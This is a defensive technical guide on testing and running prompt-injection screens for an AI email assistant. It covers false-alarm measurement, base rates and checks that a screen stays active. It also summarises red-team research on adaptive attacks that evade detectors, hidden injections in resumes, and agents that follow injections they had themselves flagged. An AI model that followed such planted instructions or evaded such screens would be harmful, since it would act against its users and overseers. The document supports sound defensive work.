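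**Emergency access** is for cases where the screen has failed and people can't wait for the repair. Mozilla used a similar temporary fix, which suspended the rechecks for a short time. Mozilla controlled the fix and removed it once the new certificate was available. While the email assistant reads unscreened messages, it should lose the same abilities that it loses after a timeout. The software should end the access automatically after, say, an hour, then screen those messages before it restores the assistant's abilities.

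The people authorised to open emergency access also need to practise doing so. Saint-Andre and Miller found that poor documentation and inexperience with emergency procedures delayed Mozilla's response. A company that first tries its procedure during an outage may find that the password it needs is stored in the system that has failed.

**Approval by a second person** suits unusual cases because it takes time. If each decision takes two minutes, 30 requests a day take an hour, and an approver in a hurry may start approving everything. The approver should read the original message as plain text, along with the action it would allow. A summary from the assistant isn't a safe basis for the decision, because an injection in the message may change the summary.

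**Quarantine** has few drawbacks and helps almost everybody. The screen keeps the blocked message and shows the user who sent it and when, without passing its text to the assistant. The user or a reviewer can then read it in an ordinary mail program, where instructions to a language model have no effect. Releasing the message to the assistant should be a separate step with its own permission, because someone who has read it hasn't necessarily agreed to let the assistant act on it.

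An **appeal** should correct the rule as well as the decision. In *Unsigned extension unable to install in Firefox Nightly* (2015), a mailing-list thread about the add-on HTTPS Everywhere, a developer complained that Mozilla's automated check always sent the add-on for manual review, which took a couple of days. Mozilla had promised a way to prevent repeated flags, but it wasn't ready, so the developers had to wait for each release. A builder can avoid this by counting successful appeals for each rule and revising the rules whose decisions are overturned most often. Replies to an appeal shouldn't reveal exact scores or patterns, because an attacker could appeal too.

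A **special build** is a separate version of the software that still has the switch. Mozilla's unbranded builds look different from ordinary Firefox and come only in US English, which probably discourages everyday use. A special build of the email assistant could go further by not connecting to real mail accounts, so that an engineer who forgets to turn the screen back on exposes only test data.

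**Staged updates** let the builder try a new rule or classifier on a few accounts and return to the previous version if it blocks too much. The builder should keep the old version ready and check that it still runs. Staging doesn't help with a fault tied to a date. Mozilla had introduced signing over several releases, but the certificate still failed everywhere on the same night. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on some test machines to future dates, which would reveal such a fault early.

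The logs for all of these remedies may hold private messages and working injections, so the company should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them. An agent with access to other systems shouldn't read the logged text, because an attack that the screen caught earlier could succeed when the agent reads it in the log.

### A separate workspace for the analyst

The analyst needs a scoped exception, and the safest place for it is a separate workspace where a successful injection can do very little. She doesn't need emergency access or a switch in her ordinary assistant. The work could go like this:

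1. The screen quarantines an attack email as usual. The analyst copies it to the workspace, and a simple program, without a language model, removes customers' names and other private details that it can recognise. She checks the result, because such programs miss things.
2. The workspace starts a fresh session for each sample. The model there has no tools, no stored memory, no passwords and no network connection of its own. It can only return text.
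3. The screen scores the sample and records the result but doesn't block it. This exception applies only to the analyst's team, only in the workspace, and for a limited period such as three months.
4. The model writes a summary, which the workspace displays as plain text, without working links or images.
5. The analyst compares the summary with the sample before she relies on it.

If the samples are too confidential to send to an outside provider, the model and every layer of the screen have to run on the company's own computers. Otherwise the workspace would prevent harmful actions but still expose the text.

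The summary may quote the attacker's instruction, and if the analyst emailed it to a colleague, the ordinary assistant would read that instruction. One solution is to let only a short form leave the workspace automatically, with fixed choices for the type of attack and its apparent aim. The injection could still cause a wrong choice, but the form couldn't include its wording. If the analyst wants to share a full report, she can write it herself, and the ordinary screen will check it when it arrives. The screen may quarantine a report that quotes an attack, but a colleague can still read it there without the assistant.

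The arrangement slows some of her work. She can't ask the model in the workspace whether the same attacker wrote to anyone else, because it has no access to the company's mail. She can instead search for the sender's address in an ordinary mail program, without giving the attack text to a model with access to private data. If she later asks to give the workspace that access, a second person should decide, because the exception is safe only while the model has nothing to leak and no way to act.

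## Measuring detection and false alarms

The company could also test its screen on the analyst's 40 emails, but they would make a poor test by themselves. If she took them from quarantine, the screen has already caught every one, so it would get a perfect score. The emails also can't show how often the screen blocks ordinary email.

### A test procedure

A fair test has five steps:

1. Define the decision. Write down what the screen judges (a passage, a message or a whole task), what counts as an attack, and how to count a check that gives no verdict.
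2. Collect attacks and ordinary inputs from every route by which text reaches the model.
3. Divide them into tuning data, for adjusting the screen, and test data, for measuring it.
4. Choose the threshold using only the tuning data, then leave it alone.
5. Run the screen on the test data and report both kinds of error by source, language and task, with the number of cases behind each figure.

The false alarm rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per tool result or per task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo. These errors would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks, because many tasks use several tool results and dropping one can stop the task.

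The false-alarm rate also depends on how refusals are counted. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge webpages, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of them. When the pages were in HTML, it flagged 6.5% of the clean pages it judged. If each refusal counts as a flag, as it would in a system that fails closed, the figure is 23.6%.

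The best source of ordinary inputs is the system the screen will protect. *Passing the Test You Trained On* describes a way to collect harmless tool results without labeling them by hand. Software makes the correct tool calls for each task in a simulated environment that contains no attacks. It then plants an injection, repeats the calls, and labels any result that changed as an attack. A builder could do the same in a test copy of the email assistant.

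The harmless inputs should include difficult ones, such as the security team's bulletin about invoices. These should be in a separate group, because a test made up mostly of them would exaggerate the everyday false positive rate. People have to check the labels on these texts. For *PIDS-Bench*, two people independently judged whether each of 200 difficult prompts was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

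A threshold chosen on the test data makes a detector look better than it is. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) set thresholds this way in *PromptShield* and acknowledged that they should have used separate data. Reusing a threshold from an earlier version of a detector is also unreliable. *PIDS-Bench* trained the same DeBERTa model five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold on the tuning data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

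Overall rates can hide a serious problem in one group. A screen that wrongly flags 0.1% of 9,000 English emails and 5% of 1,000 Portuguese ones has an overall false positive rate of only 0.59%. Testers should record the language of the attack separately from that of the surrounding text. In 24.4% of the attacked pages that Chen and colleagues built, the two had no language in common, usually because the injection was in English and the page was not.

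### When attacks are rare

Suppose a screen reads 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It detects 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 true alarms on the attacks and 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are attacks. A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm would need 168 hours to check them all.

A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the screen caught all 100 attacks, only 1% of its alarms would be right. A lower false positive rate helps much more:

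| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

*PIDS-Bench* reports the same effect for a detector with an F1 score above 0.98. About 89% of its alarms would be right if one in 10 inputs were an attack, but only 7% if one in 1,000 were.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading when attacks are rare. The screen in the example classifies 99.0% of the inputs correctly, but a screen that never flags anything would classify 99.99% of them correctly.

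### Hidden text in real resumes

The calculation depends on how common attacks are, and few people have measured this in real applications. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden injections in 2,030 of them, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% among recent applicants and 0.91% in a second collection that went back to 2019.

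More than 90% of these resumes contained no explicit instruction. Most applicants hid extra skills, experience or phrases from the job advertisement in text that a program would read but a recruiter wouldn't see. The researchers call this "data injection", but under a strict definition it is deception rather than prompt injection. Going by their percentages, about 140 resumes, or roughly one in 1,400, contained an instruction to the model.

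A program first searched each PDF for text that a person would struggle to see, such as text smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the background. GPT-5 then read only the suspicious excerpts and judged whether each was a deliberate manipulation or an accident of formatting. As a cross-check, the researchers gave GPT-5 pictures of the pages and all the extracted text, and asked it which text was not visible in the pictures. The second method cost 134 times as much per resume, so they used the first for the full count.

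Both methods worked on 62,029 of the resumes, and the researchers checked samples of the results by hand:

| Flagged by | Resumes | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Search for hidden text only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison with pictures only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a lower bound. However, these checks imply that about one in seven of the counted resumes was a false alarm, so the true rate could be slightly lower unless both methods missed many cases. The study didn't examine whether the hidden text affected any hiring decision.

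The researchers also tried three general detectors on 10,000 of the resumes, of which 100 had hidden injections. DataSentinel found 87 of the 100 but also flagged nearly every harmless resume. Meta's Prompt Guard found five and raised about six false alarms. Its accuracy was 98.99%, just below the 99% a detector would get by flagging nothing. These detectors use only the text, and the text of a hidden skills list looks like that of an ordinary one.

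A screen might detect 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs. If one input in 100 were an attack, as with these resumes, about half of its alarms would be correct. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on roughly one page per 100,000 web addresses, and at that rate only about one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, one detector caught every attack hidden in academic papers, resumes and emails, but also flagged every harmless document. Another flagged none of the harmless documents but missed every attack.

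To compare detectors fairly, the tester adjusts each one's threshold until they all wrongly flag the same share of the same harmless texts, then counts the attacks each one catches. At its default threshold, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks in the test by Jacob and colleagues and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. Raising the threshold cut false alarms to about 1% but also reduced the share of attacks caught to 12.8%. InjecGuard caught 20.4% at that false alarm rate, although Prompt Guard had the higher AUC.

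Jacob and colleagues' detector caught 94.8% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 65.3% at 0.1%. It had an advantage over the other detectors because its training attacks followed some of the same templates as the test attacks, though the wording and source texts differed.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because harmless prompts dominate real traffic. When attacks are as rare as one in 10,000 prompts, even a 1% false positive rate is too high if a person has to review every alarm.

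F1 scores can also favour the wrong detector. In Chen and colleagues' test, where half of the pages contained an attack, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 score of the general-purpose models but flagged 14.3% of the clean HTML pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower F1 score and flagged 4.0%. Judging from their accuracy, Astra caught about 97% of the attacks and Opus about 80%. On a million clean pages, Astra would raise about 100,000 more false alarms than Opus, and few operators would accept that many to catch the extra attacks.

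Detectors have to be compared on the same harmless texts because a detector's false positive rate varies with the type of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI's second classifier flagged 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of tool results from AgentDojo and 66.9% of those from τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service work. Many tool results are short records in an unusual format. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to one containing only a notice that a password had been updated.

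Judges that answer only yes or no have no threshold to adjust. Fomin gave a Llama judge four different sets of instructions, and its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false positive rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false positive rate. A tester can still compare such a judge with a classifier by setting the classifier's threshold so that both have the same false positive rate.

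### How many test cases are enough

If a screen's true false positive rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors on n harmless inputs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true false-positive rate is 7.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 50 harmless inputs is 2.5%. So a test with no false positives in 50 cases, such as Fokou's test of PARALLAX's default setting, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7% (the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval).

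Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, with one-sided 95% confidence, takes about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. A screen with a rate of exactly 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of achieving that, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If one false alarm occurs, the number of inputs needed rises to about 4,700.

Published tests often use few harmless queries. *PVDetector* (2026) set its threshold so that at most 1% of harmless queries would raise an alarm, but used only 100 queries to set it. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.4%. The paper measured performance on other queries, which is the right precaution.

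The resume study has a similar weakness. A hand check of 100 resumes that neither method flagged found no injections, but that result is compatible with hidden injections in up to 3.6% of all the unflagged resumes, or about 2,200. The two methods together found only about 720, so the check can't rule out a true rate well above 1%.

Similar cases add less information than independent ones. The Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, which suggests a false-alarm rate of at most 1.1%. But those results came from only 97 tasks, and if results from the same task tend to be alike, the limit could be as high as 3.7%. On τ-bench, the same detector flagged 0.7% of harmless results.

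Detection rates are uncertain too. A screen that catches 95 of 100 attacks may have a true detection rate anywhere from 89% to 98%. Many papers estimate such ranges with a bootstrap, in which software draws many random samples from the test cases, allowing repeats, and records how much the result varies. This works well when errors are common, but not when the test had none, because every new sample will also contain none and the estimated range will have zero width.

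### Leaked tests and unfamiliar data

Test cases can leak into training data, as paraphrased attacks may have done in the test of the three-layer chatbot defence. The detector can then score well on cases it has practically seen before. To prevent this, the *PIDS-Bench* researchers put every paraphrase in the same part of the data as its original. They also published checksums, short codes that reveal whether a file has changed. Combining public datasets can cause the same problem, and *Confidently Wrong* cites the Gate AI evaluation for removing duplicates across datasets.

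Removing copies of test examples from the training data isn't enough if the training and test texts have the same form. *Passing the Test You Trained On* compared PIGuard's published training data with BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. The training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, but none of the attacks that BIPIA reserves for testing. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of those reserved attacks but only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo.

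PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When the same attacks appeared inside τ-bench tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases with attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those with new attacks. Only nine attacks were new, so the comparison is rough, but familiar wording evidently gave PIGuard no large advantage. Horizon-Labs, the detector that did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. An audit of that part of its training data found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

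Holding out whole datasets gives a better idea of how well a detector will work on unfamiliar text. In Fomin's tests of this kind, described earlier, AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, depending on which of four language models the classifier used.

The results for ordinary business email are the most relevant to the assistant. Fomin's classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from Enron, a former energy company, when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two figures come from different samples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A company that relied on the first figure could end up blocking about one in six harmless emails.

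A fix for false alarms can also work only on prompts that resemble the new training data, so testing on those alone can overstate the improvement. *PIDS-Bench* reports that adding 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data of a DeBERTa detector cut its false positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on test prompts the researchers had written in a similar style. On security-related prompts from public collections, the rate barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%.

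### Testing the detector and testing the whole system

A detector test stops once the detector has classified the input, while a test of the whole system lets the agent act, then checks whether the attacker achieved their goal and whether the agent completed the user's task.

A model that can detect an attack may still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to judge attacked pages, then had the same models carry out a user's task on those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the page when asked to judge it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. This supports screening in a separate step, because a model that can recognise an attack may not look for one while it is working on a task.

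*WAInjectBench* (2025) tests detectors for web agents. In its tests, a combination of detectors had a false positive rate close to the sum of their separate rates, because the detectors tended to flag different harmless texts.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Results for attacks | Results for harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PIDS-Bench* | Detector | Share flagged, including disguised attacks | Share of harmless prompts flagged |
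| *WAInjectBench* | Detector | Share flagged, by type of attack | Share of harmless content flagged, by category |
| *Passing the Test You Trained On* | Detector, on an agent's tool results | Share flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Share of results flagged, and tasks this would stop |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Detector, and model acting as an agent | Share flagged, and share followed | Share of clean pages flagged |
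| AgentDojo | Whole agent | Share that achieve their goal | Share of user tasks completed |

LivePI also tests whole agents, but on a real machine with real accounts.

A system test must measure how many harmless tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. Testing the detector alone can only estimate how many harmless tasks would fail because of false alarms, since the agent might find the information elsewhere after a tool result is blocked, or the task might end there.

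The builder can run the same tasks in a test copy of the system with and without attacks, and with the screen on and off. Each of the four combinations needs several runs because agents don't always act the same way twice. Suppose the agent completes 80 of 100 harmless tasks with the screen off and 74 with it on, while successful attacks fall from 20 to four in every 100 attempts. The screen then prevents 16 attacks per 100 attempts, but the agent completes six fewer harmless tasks per 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how rare attacks are.

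System tests are slow, and it may be unclear which layer was responsible when one fails. Detector tests can cover thousands of texts in minutes, so it makes sense to use them to choose the layers and set thresholds, then test the complete system on fewer cases.

### A trial in logging mode

No collected test set matches live traffic exactly, so the builder should also run the new screen on real inputs in logging-only mode while an older screen continues to block attacks. If there is no older screen, the assistant should not be able to access private files or send email during the trial.

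Suppose the company with 100 employees runs a trial for 20 working days. At 5,000 emails a day, the screen checks 100,000 emails. If its false positive rate is 1%, it flags about 1,000 harmless emails, which is plenty for a good estimate. A person reading one a minute would take about 17 hours to review them all.

The trial is much less informative about detection. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, only ten arrive, and catching nine of them is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. A reviewer who read 1,000 random emails from the roughly 99,000 that the screen didn't flag would have about a 1% chance of finding the missed attack. Reading some emails that scored just below the threshold may improve the odds. To measure the detection rate reliably, the builder has to plant attacks in a test copy.

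Chen and colleagues drew on a year of logs from a working browser agent. They took about 1.15 million pages that a classifier or a pattern had flagged and removed duplicates. Three language models then judged each remaining page twice, and the researchers kept the 5.3% that got at least four of the six votes. Every candidate already looked suspicious, so 5.3% is not the share of all webpages that contain injections. The collection also leaves out attacks that both the classifier and the patterns missed, so a detector's results on it may be too favourable.

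Logging reduces privacy because it creates a new store of private messages, some of which people have to read. Chen and colleagues masked personal details before the models judged the pages, then had another model replace names, brands and addresses with invented ones. People inspected about a tenth of the results. HireEZ removed names and contact details before Zhang and colleagues analysed the resumes. The researchers cannot release the resumes because of privacy rules and contracts, so outsiders cannot check the count.

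Masking can hide evidence that a reviewer needs, such as a sender's address that imitates a colleague's. The email assistant's operator could instead save only the score, source and language of most messages. It would keep the text of flagged messages and a small random sample, and delete that text after review. Recipients could review their own flagged messages so that no colleague has to read them, but they may misjudge a well-disguised attack.

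Outside senders haven't agreed to the trial, which is a reason to keep it short. The company receives 3,000 harmless emails in less than a day, but one day's mail may not include month-end invoices or newsletters, which the screen might block. A trial of a few weeks would cover most of the regular mail.

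## Testing against adaptive attackers and checking that the screen stays on

A trial on ordinary mail includes only the attacks that people happen to send during the trial, so it can't show what an attacker would do after the screen blocked a first attempt. To find out, a tester has to play the attacker by trying an injection, looking at the result, and changing the injection until it works or the budget runs out. An attack adjusted to a particular defence in this way is called an adaptive attack.

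### Why old attacks make a screen look stronger

The builder has usually seen the old attacks, or others like them, while writing the rules and training the classifier. A fixed test set also counts every attack equally. A screen that blocks 98 of 100 old attacks has a 98% detection rate, but an attacker who finds the two that get through can send only those.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%.

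Four of the 12 were detectors like those used in input screens. Attack success rates exceeded 90% against ProtectAI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and reached 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful injections weren't obviously harmful, so the detectors couldn't have flagged them without flagging more harmless text. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either.

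Everyday attackers will probably have less success than Nasr and colleagues, who assumed plenty of computing power. Their automated attacks also received each detector's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A stranger who emails the assistant would normally see neither, though they could practise on their own copy of an open classifier. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

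Automated attacks also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while people in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them. A builder who can't afford a competition can at least ask a colleague who didn't write the rules to spend a few days trying to get past them.

### Later tests of the same kind

Newer tests mostly show the same pattern, with less extreme numbers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested several defences, including PIGuard, on a small model. On average, the most successful attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. The adaptive tests used only 40 cases, chosen because the model was vulnerable in them, so 41.8% is a stress-test result rather than an expected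 rate.

One newer defence did better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method that teaches an agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who revised their injections about 250 times succeeded in at most 10% of 40 similarly difficult cases.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from models with nine different defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. That result doesn't carry over to input screens, because they have to recognise instructions whose wording isn't known in advance, whereas an output filter can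 search for a secret it already has.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent attacks in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They tested seven models in 100 scenarios, without safety classifiers around the Gemini models. An attack succeeded if the agent made a specific tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, withstood 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and all 320 attempts in 66. Three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) each withstood all 320 in only one scenario.

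The result depended heavily on the attacker. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, none succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts in any of the 100 scenarios. A tester who used only those models would have found no weakness, so a test report should name the attacking model and give the number of attempts it was allowed.

### The effect of repeated attempts

If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is:

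1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. Sending the same text to a fixed rule 20 times gives the same result each time. Some targets are also harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed half the time on one task in ten and never on the others. The average success rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts on each task break only about 10% of the tasks.

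Learning has the opposite effect, because each failure may help the attacker improve the next attempt. Kurakin and colleagues' attacks broke 13% of Argon's scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant success rate per attempt, they would have broken about 26% within 320 attempts, but they broke 34%. Later attempts apparently worked better, although with 100 scenarios the difference could be chance.

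The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an example of the first effect. In the security company Gray Swan's benchmark of very strong attacks, 4.7% of single attempts succeeded, rising to 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within 10 and 99% within 100. Testers therefore have to measure repeated attempts directly rather than extrapolate from the single-attempt rate.

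Published figures on prompt injection are incomplete. In a VentureBeat comparison from around May 2026, Anthropic showed how attack success rose with repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google published no injection results. Independent testing has since filled some gaps. Gray Swan runs its injection benchmark on many companies' models, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from December. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* includes OpenAI's own figures from August.

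| Model and date (2026) | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% | Not given | TechRepublic |
| Gemini 4 Argon, November | Google DeepMind's scenarios, outside defences off | Not given | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 | Kurakin and colleagues |
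| Gemini 4 Argon, December | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, December | Gray Swan benchmark | Not given | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

The two rows for Argon differ because they involve different attackers, goals and numbers of attempts. The July and December results may not be comparable either, since Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* mentions a version 2.0 of the benchmark. None of the figures measures the chance that an attack on a real company succeeds.

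An attack's chance of success also depends on the agent's environment. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not.

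The builder of the email assistant should test with a number of attempts that an attacker could realistically make. Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing, so a result based on a single attempt is of little use. Limiting messages per sender helps only until the attacker changes address.

### Testing the screen by itself

The rates in the table above are for models, not screens, and a weak screen can go unnoticed when the model behind it resists attacks. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that the screen and the model make independent mistakes.

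| Screen | Attack success if the model follows 1% of injections | Attack success if the model follows 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 90% of attacks | 0.1% | 5% |
| Detects 20% of attacks | 0.8% | 40% |

With the resistant model, 200 test attacks would succeed an average of 0.2 times with the good screen and 1.6 times with the bad one, so the two screens could easily look the same. The company would discover the difference when it moved to a cheaper model and attacks began to succeed 40% of the time.

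To test the screen alone, the builder can replace the assistant's model with a simple program that only records the text it receives. An attack that reaches the recorder has passed the screen. The tester then needs to check that it is still an attack, because an injection can be reworded so much that no model would follow it. One way is to give the text to an undefended model in an isolated test copy. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, partly because automated graders can be fooled.

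The report should include both whether the screen flagged each attack and whether the model followed it. In the adaptive version of BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues defined a successful attack before the first attempt. This stops a tester from counting near misses as successes, or the reverse.

The whole system still needs a separate test of how many user tasks it completes. In one test that Help Net Security describes, Prompt Guard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent using Prompt Guard finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

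### Zero successes and guaranteed properties

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but a true success rate of about 2% could also produce it.

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared two pairs of defences that both had an observed attack success rate of zero across 30 malicious scenarios with 12 attack variants each. The first pair was a gate that refused risky tool calls unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and a check that limited each call to permitted recipients and values. The second was a warning in the prompt and a keyword filter. The first pair allowed all 20 harmless tasks, while the second blocked all of them.

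The zeros had different causes. In further tests with adaptive attacks, the model proposed the forbidden action in more than half of the cases, and the gate refused every time because the model couldn't write the confirmation record. The second pair depended on how the model reacted to the warning. It often proposed the action but left out details that the tool needed. The keyword filter gave little protection by itself. Attacks succeeded against it in 20% of the fixed tests and in 83% of cases after seven rounds of rewording.

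Neither pair kept its zero rate in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the first let through 0.5% of attacks and the second 1.9%, compared with 4.3% with no defence. All three attacks that passed the first pair changed a password, an action that the gate's rule didn't cover. Yin treats this as outside the guarantee, which is fair, but it means that the guarantee covers only the listed actions. On AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks, the first pair gave no clear improvement.

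Yin, the study's only author, built the main test environment, the scenarios and the defences. Yin also sorted 22 defences by the kind of guarantee they offer, and checked the sorting with language-model raters from a single family. No other person rated the defences. Yin accepts that agreement between these raters shows that the procedure is repeatable, not that the categories are right. The distinction between the two zeros doesn't depend on the ratings, because it follows from who can write the confirmation record.

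Guarantees of this kind also need adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the attacker knows the policy and may try to deceive the person who approves actions. The procedure also counts approval requests, since a gate that requires approval for every action is hard to use.

The builder of an input screen can guarantee that no text reaches the model without a verdict, but not that the screen will detect every attack. If only the screening service holds the model's password, every request has to go through that service.

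### Checks for a screen that is always on

A check designed to always run can still be skipped because of a mistake in the code. Yin's gate searched for recipients in fields with names such as "recipient", but the field in AgentDojo's email tool was named "recipients", so the check on email recipients never ran. Nothing was wrongly blocked and no error appeared. Only a test containing something the gate had to block would have exposed the gap.

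The checks below use harmless test phrases that the screen is set to block. Each layer needs its own phrase, because a phrase that the rules catch doesn't show whether the judge is running. Each check also needs an ordinary text that the screen must let through, because otherwise a screen that blocked everything would pass the check.

| Check | Expected result | Automate before every release? |
|---|---|---|
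| Send the test phrases through every entry point | The screen logs a verdict each time, and no phrase reaches the model | Yes |
| Choose the weakest permitted settings, then delete or damage the settings file | The screen still blocks the phrases | Yes |
| Restart, update, and restore from a backup | The screen is working before the assistant handles any text | Yes for restarts and updates; practise restoring a few times a year |
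| Stop each layer, slow it down, or make it return nonsense | The promised response follows, such as holding the message, and the log records a failed check | Yes, with an occasional drill for the staff |
| Create a short exception and move the test clock past its end | The exempt text passes before the end and not after it, even following a restart | Yes |
| Change a threshold, a rule and an exception | The log shows who changed what and when, and the agent's account can't edit the log | Yes |

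A release that fails any automated check shouldn't go out. The second check should include an attempt to change the settings from the agent's own account, which the operating system should refuse.

Automated tests cover only the entry points on the builder's list. If a programmer adds calendar invitations to the assistant and forgets to update the list, every test will still pass, even though the invitations go unscreened. A person should review each new feature for new sources of text. An automated check can help by rejecting any code that calls the model without going through the screening service.

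The live system may also have different settings from the test copy. The operator can send a test phrase through the live system every hour and raise an alarm if the screen doesn't block it. Comparing the number of inputs with the number of verdicts catches other gaps. If the model received 5,000 emails yesterday and the screen recorded 4,960 verdicts, 40 emails reached the model unchecked.

Making a check stricter so that it fails safely can block ordinary work. When Yin extended the gate to cover more tools and fields in AgentDojo's travel tasks, the gate blocked 29 calls, 28 of which were legitimate emails to the user's wife. Each correction to a check should therefore go through the same tests for false alarms as a new rule.

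### Keeping the screen working

**Regression tests** rerun old cases to check that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. Whenever an attack gets through, the builder adds it to the test set with a harmless text that resembles it, and also adds any messages that were wrongly blocked. The builder should rerun the set after every change to the rules, the classifier, the judge or its instructions, or the software that prepares the text.

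A large set of attacks isn't necessarily varied. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on the successful attacks from two automated tools. One tool had produced 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. In the hardest test, the copy trained on the larger collection fell for attacks in 19 of 40 cases, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. The comparison is rough because it has only 40 cases, but it is a good reason to group regression tests by technique and report a result for each group, so that 1,000 versions of one trick don't hide a failure on another.

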